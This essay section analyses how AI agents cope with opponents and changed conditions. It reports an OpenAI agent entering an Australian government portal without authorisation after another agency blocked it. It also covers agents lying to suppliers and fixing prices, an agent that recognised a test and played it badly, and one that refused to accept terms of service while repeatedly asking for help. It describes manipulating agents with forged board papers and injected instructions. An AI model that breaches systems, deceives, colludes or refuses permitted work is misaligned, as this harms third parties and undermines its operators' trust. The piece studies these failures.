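The opposition that certainly mattered came from Anthropic. It noticed the sustained activity, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic could cut off access to Claude without finding a gap in Claude's understanding of anyone's network. An agent running on computers its operators controlled would not have faced that kind of opponent.

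### The Medicare portal breach

The attackers in the 2025 campaign set out to break into networks, whereas an OpenAI agent broke into one during a research task in June 2026. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported in September that the agent had accessed public and non-public Australian government files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records,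 personal information or login details.

The first agency's barrier held, but the agent could look for figures on medical spending in more than one place, so it gave up on that target and tried another, which did not block it. The account of that night doesn't mention anyone at either agency responding to the agent. The breach therefore shows that the agent could recover from a fixed obstacle, but not how it would have handled a defender.

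Nothing stopped the agent at the second agency. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs, but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff opened it twelve weeks after the agent had been inside the portal, then needed several days to confirm that the weakness was real.

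## AI agents facing unhelpful people, institutions and changed conditions

Outside computer security, agents mostly meet ordinary resistance, such as a customer who haggles, a supplier who won't lower a price, a form that requires a date of birth, or a street where the traffic lights have gone out. Records of these cases often include what the agent did after something went wrong. They also suggest causes of failure other than a flawed world model, such as a tendency to please people or to avoid acting.

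### A shopkeeper among friends and pranksters

Project Vend, the Claude-run shop that Marcus criticised, opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, with the testing company Andon Labs as a partner. Employees asked for goods over Slack, and the agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers and set prices. In the first phase, it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run the shop.

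Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. Its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. The improvement didn't come from the better model alone, because the tools and instructions changed too, and Anthropic counts the forced checks among the most effective changes. An agent that doesn't know what things cost can still do well if it has to look them up every time.

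Customers who set out to trick the agent still succeeded:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent was ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
- Someone reported shoplifting. The agent tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed down when a colleague said it had no authority to employ people.
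- During a vote on a name for a second AI agent, which was to act as chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted his way. The agent ended up announcing that a human employee had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

The agent corrected the first two mistakes as soon as someone explained them, but it didn't notice any of the three by itself. A defender who wants an agent to fail won't explain its mistakes.

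The AI chief executive was supposed to provide some of that supervision. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

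### Three weeks in a newsroom

In late 2025, Anthropic lent the shopkeeping agent to the Wall Street Journal, whose journalists tried to outwit it. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, covers two versions of the agent.

The first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It stuck to its rules while only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

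The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and reported to the AI chief executive. It ended the giveaway and at first turned down requests for lower prices. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged company charter and minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to these papers, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed the papers and accepted them, and everything was free again.

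Persistence probably mattered as much as cunning. Repeated attempts can help an agent's opponents as well as the agent. If 70 people each try twice, independently, an agent that refuses 99% of manipulative requests still has about a 76% chance of granting at least one. One success was enough here, because a price of zero applied to everybody. The journalists could practise on the agent itself rather than a copy, because it kept trading with them after each attempt and they lost nothing when an attempt failed.

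Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. That explanation fits the tungsten cubes and the refunds, but the forged minutes are harder to classify. The forger gave the agent its false belief about who was in charge, and many human shopkeepers would also have hesitated over official-looking papers, though most would have phoned someone to ask. The agent may have had an adequate picture of how a company works but lacked the habit of checking a document that told it to abandon its only goal.

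Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation: the agent lost track of its goals as its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) filled up. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models in a simulated vending business and found little support for that explanation, because their breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up. Models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into a loop of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered.

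A shorter trial in 2026 went better for the agent. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that had to buy supplies for a conference. The article doesn't name the underlying model. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. The night before the conference it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time.

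Vendo's false records are a better example of a faulty world model than anything in the newsroom, because the agent's account of its orders no longer matched the facts. The errors resulted from too much work, not from the attempts to deceive Vendo. Vendo also recovered, because it still had a night to reorder. But the trial doesn't establish that newer agents can resist a forger, because models are specially trained to refuse requests for weapons and drugs, and a forged letter asking for free snacks might have worked.

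### Honest and dishonest sellers

The shops had no control group, since their customers, tools and models all changed over time. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran a more controlled comparison at Microsoft. In their simulated market, AI agents shop for customers who want, say, a particular dish at a restaurant with parking, and other AI agents answer for the businesses. The researchers kept the market the same and changed only how one business described itself. The description was either honest or contained one of five tricks:

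- fake awards and certificates
- invented reviews
- warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants
- a false instruction to the shopping agent to choose this business
- a more alarming false instruction, with claims that rivals were under investigation

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of the tricks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the last trick worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and false instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

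The same model, Sonnet 4.5, accepted the forged board papers. It probably did worse there partly because the opponents were different. A business in the simulation had one fixed description and couldn't improve it after a failure, whereas the journalists could talk to the agent for weeks and try something new each time. The agents' jobs also differed. A shopping agent serves its customer and has no reason to please a restaurant, but the shopkeeper's job was to satisfy the people who were trying to cheat it. A good result against a fixed list of tricks is therefore poor evidence that an agent would resist an opponent who can keep inventing new ones.

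The market also exposed a weakness that required no dishonesty. When several businesses sent offers, the shopping agents usually took the one that arrived first. Depending on the model and market, they chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o reached 100% in some conditions. In the simulation, a customer's benefit from a purchase is

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

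where $V$ is what the customer would pay to have the need met, $P$ is the price, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $V$ at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, a suitable first offer at $11 is worth $9 to the customer, and a suitable third offer at $8 is worth $12. An agent that never waits for the third offer loses $3. If the first restaurant turns out to have no parking, the customer is $11 worse off.

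An agent like this may understand the market well but collect too little information before it acts. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 in one restaurant market reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A rival who knew about these weaknesses could exploit them by answering quickly or flooding the market with irrelevant offers. All of these models have successors, and the study can't show whether the newer models wait longer.

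Difficult customers can make an agent perform worse without lying to it. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tested that year's leading agents with both cooperative and uncooperative simulated customers. The uncooperative ones asked for services that didn't exist, went off topic, lost patience or gave incomplete information. The agents did markedly worse with these customers, making up more facts and having more conversations break down.

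### Suppliers who cheat and rivals who compete

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and is scored on its bank balance at the end. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. An agent that can't pay its $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated.

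The best agents now handle all this and still make a good profit. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the November results, lists averages of $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon and $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been fast, with Grok 4.3 finishing with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. A year's run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so an agent that usually failed to recover from a bad delivery or a bankrupt supplier probably wouldn't do this well. But every run includes the same kinds of trouble, so the scores don't show how much more the agents would earn without it.

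Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) allows a rough comparison of how models perform with and without competitors. Three models first ran a vending machine alone, then ran machines side by side at the same location. The first figure in each row is an average of six runs, and the second is an average of four games.

| Model | Alone | Against two rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
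| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

All three earned less but stayed well in profit. Even a perfect shopkeeper would earn less after two others opened next door, so the drop isn't evidence of confusion. The rivals were competing for the same customers, not trying to ruin one another, so they faced milder opposition than in the newsroom.

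The records show that the agents got around people who refused them. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for a discount, but the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Opus 5.5 understood the negotiation well enough to bluff after being refused. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers about competing prices.

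Agents deceive one another too. In an earlier contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its games. The newer Opus 5.5 considered such deals about 30 times but never took part.

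Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it recognised the simulation and remembered details from the published paper. It correctly suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It then placed only small orders, which earned no wholesale discounts, and bargained so weakly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs says that this caution explains only part of the poor score, and the agent also kept poor records. Still, the agent made poor decisions despite having a fairly accurate idea of what might go wrong. Its recognition of the test also raises doubt about the other scores, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in a real business.

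### Forms, leases and inspections

Field evidence on institutions is thin. Most of it comes from Andon Labs, and no institution in any of the cases changed its rules to stop an agent.

The clearest comes from a test that Andon Labs published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for all 15. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes what happened when the agents met ordinary online paperwork:

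- GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. It asked for human help 21 times, although the rules of the test allowed none, and it sold nothing.
- Claude Fable 5.2 refused to put a false date of birth on a form, because that would be a false statement about identity. It made 11 of the 12 sales.
- Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date of birth. It finished tasks that the other two passed to a human, and it made one sale.

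All three agents apparently understood what the forms required. The paperwork held up the two that were unwilling to lie but barely slowed the one that was willing. This gives little reason to hope that identity checks would stop a hostile AI, which would presumably lie too. However, a form that accepts any date is a weak check, and a bank that compares the answer with a passport would be harder to fool.

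The losses have less to do with institutions. Three days is a short time to build a business, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The company signed the café's lease itself, then gave an agent the budget and full authority to run the café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection, Lichtenberg reports. But an inspector who applies the usual rules isn't an opponent, and the agent had the backing of a human company. That company is also the legal employer of the San Francisco shop's staff.

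Commercial results were mixed. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before GPT replaced it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) criticised the experiment for taking up other people's time, since the agent asked suppliers to correct its mistakes and sent the police poor AI-made diagrams. His complaint is about ethics, but suppliers who agree to change a mistaken order also help the agent recover from its errors, much as the orderly institutions in Lindsay's argument make automation possible. If those suppliers wanted to stop the agent, it would lose this help.

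### Worlds whose rules change

Businesses are too complicated for anyone to say exactly what an agent believed when it went wrong, so researchers also use small artificial worlds, where they control every rule and can deliberately change one.

AutumnBench, released in 2025, has 43 such worlds, each a grid with coloured objects that move and interact. An agent first explores a world with no goal or score. It then faces one of three tasks in an altered version of that world: filling in a hidden part of a sequence of events, reaching a given arrangement, or saying when a rule has changed. The last task is the closest to a changed condition in real life. An agent can pass it only if it has learned what normally happens and keeps comparing that with what it sees.

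In a test of 517 people and three leading models from mid-2025, the people did better. More computing power helped the models in some worlds but not in others, so a lack of thinking time doesn't fully explain their difficulty.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives the player no instructions. The player has to work out what the buttons do and what counts as winning, and later levels add new elements. People could solve all the games, while the leading models at the time scored below 1%. However, the scoring penalises a player for using more moves than people need, so an agent that finished a level only after many wasted moves would also get very little credit. The figure also predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and every other model near the top of the vending table, so it is only a starting point for judging what agents can do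 now.

Both tests measure how quickly an agent can build a world model when it has none, which matters when an opponent or an accident makes its old model useless. Neither test includes anyone who resists the agent, and both remove most of the help it could get in an office, where it can read a manual, search the web or ask a colleague why the system has changed.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

Something like the taxi experiment happened in real life on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across a large part of the city. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at intersections, blocking traffic in some places, and the company suspended its service that evening.

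Waymo attributed the stops to a backlog of requests to its remote workers, though to bystanders the cars seemed to have no way to handle a junction without a traffic light. According to the company, its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In uncertain cases, however, a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The blackout produced so many of these requests at once that the workers fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for an answer.

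A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue can build up. If cars send $\lambda$ requests a minute and the workers can answer only $\mu$, then after $t$ minutes a new request has to wait about

$$\frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu} \text{ minutes.}$$

Suppose the workers can answer 60 requests a minute. At 20 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 100 a minute, 400 requests are outstanding after ten minutes, and a car that asks then will stand at the intersection for nearly seven minutes. (These numbers are invented, as Waymo didn't publish its own.)

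The stranded cars did notice that something was wrong, and in most cases they seem to have had the right rule for it. But they resolved doubt by asking human staff for help, which fails when too many cars ask at once. It works well when one light breaks, because a car loses a few seconds and avoids a possible crash. Tests of one car at one dark signal would therefore not have revealed the problem. Any group of agents that sends its difficult decisions to a small human staff has the same weakness, and an opponent could overload that staff deliberately.

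A few days later, Waymo announced a software update that tells its cars when an area has lost power, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Previously, the cars had to guess at each intersection whether the area had lost power. Waymo also said it would revise its emergency procedures. The update should help in the next power cut, but a different event that confuses many cars at once could fill the queue again.
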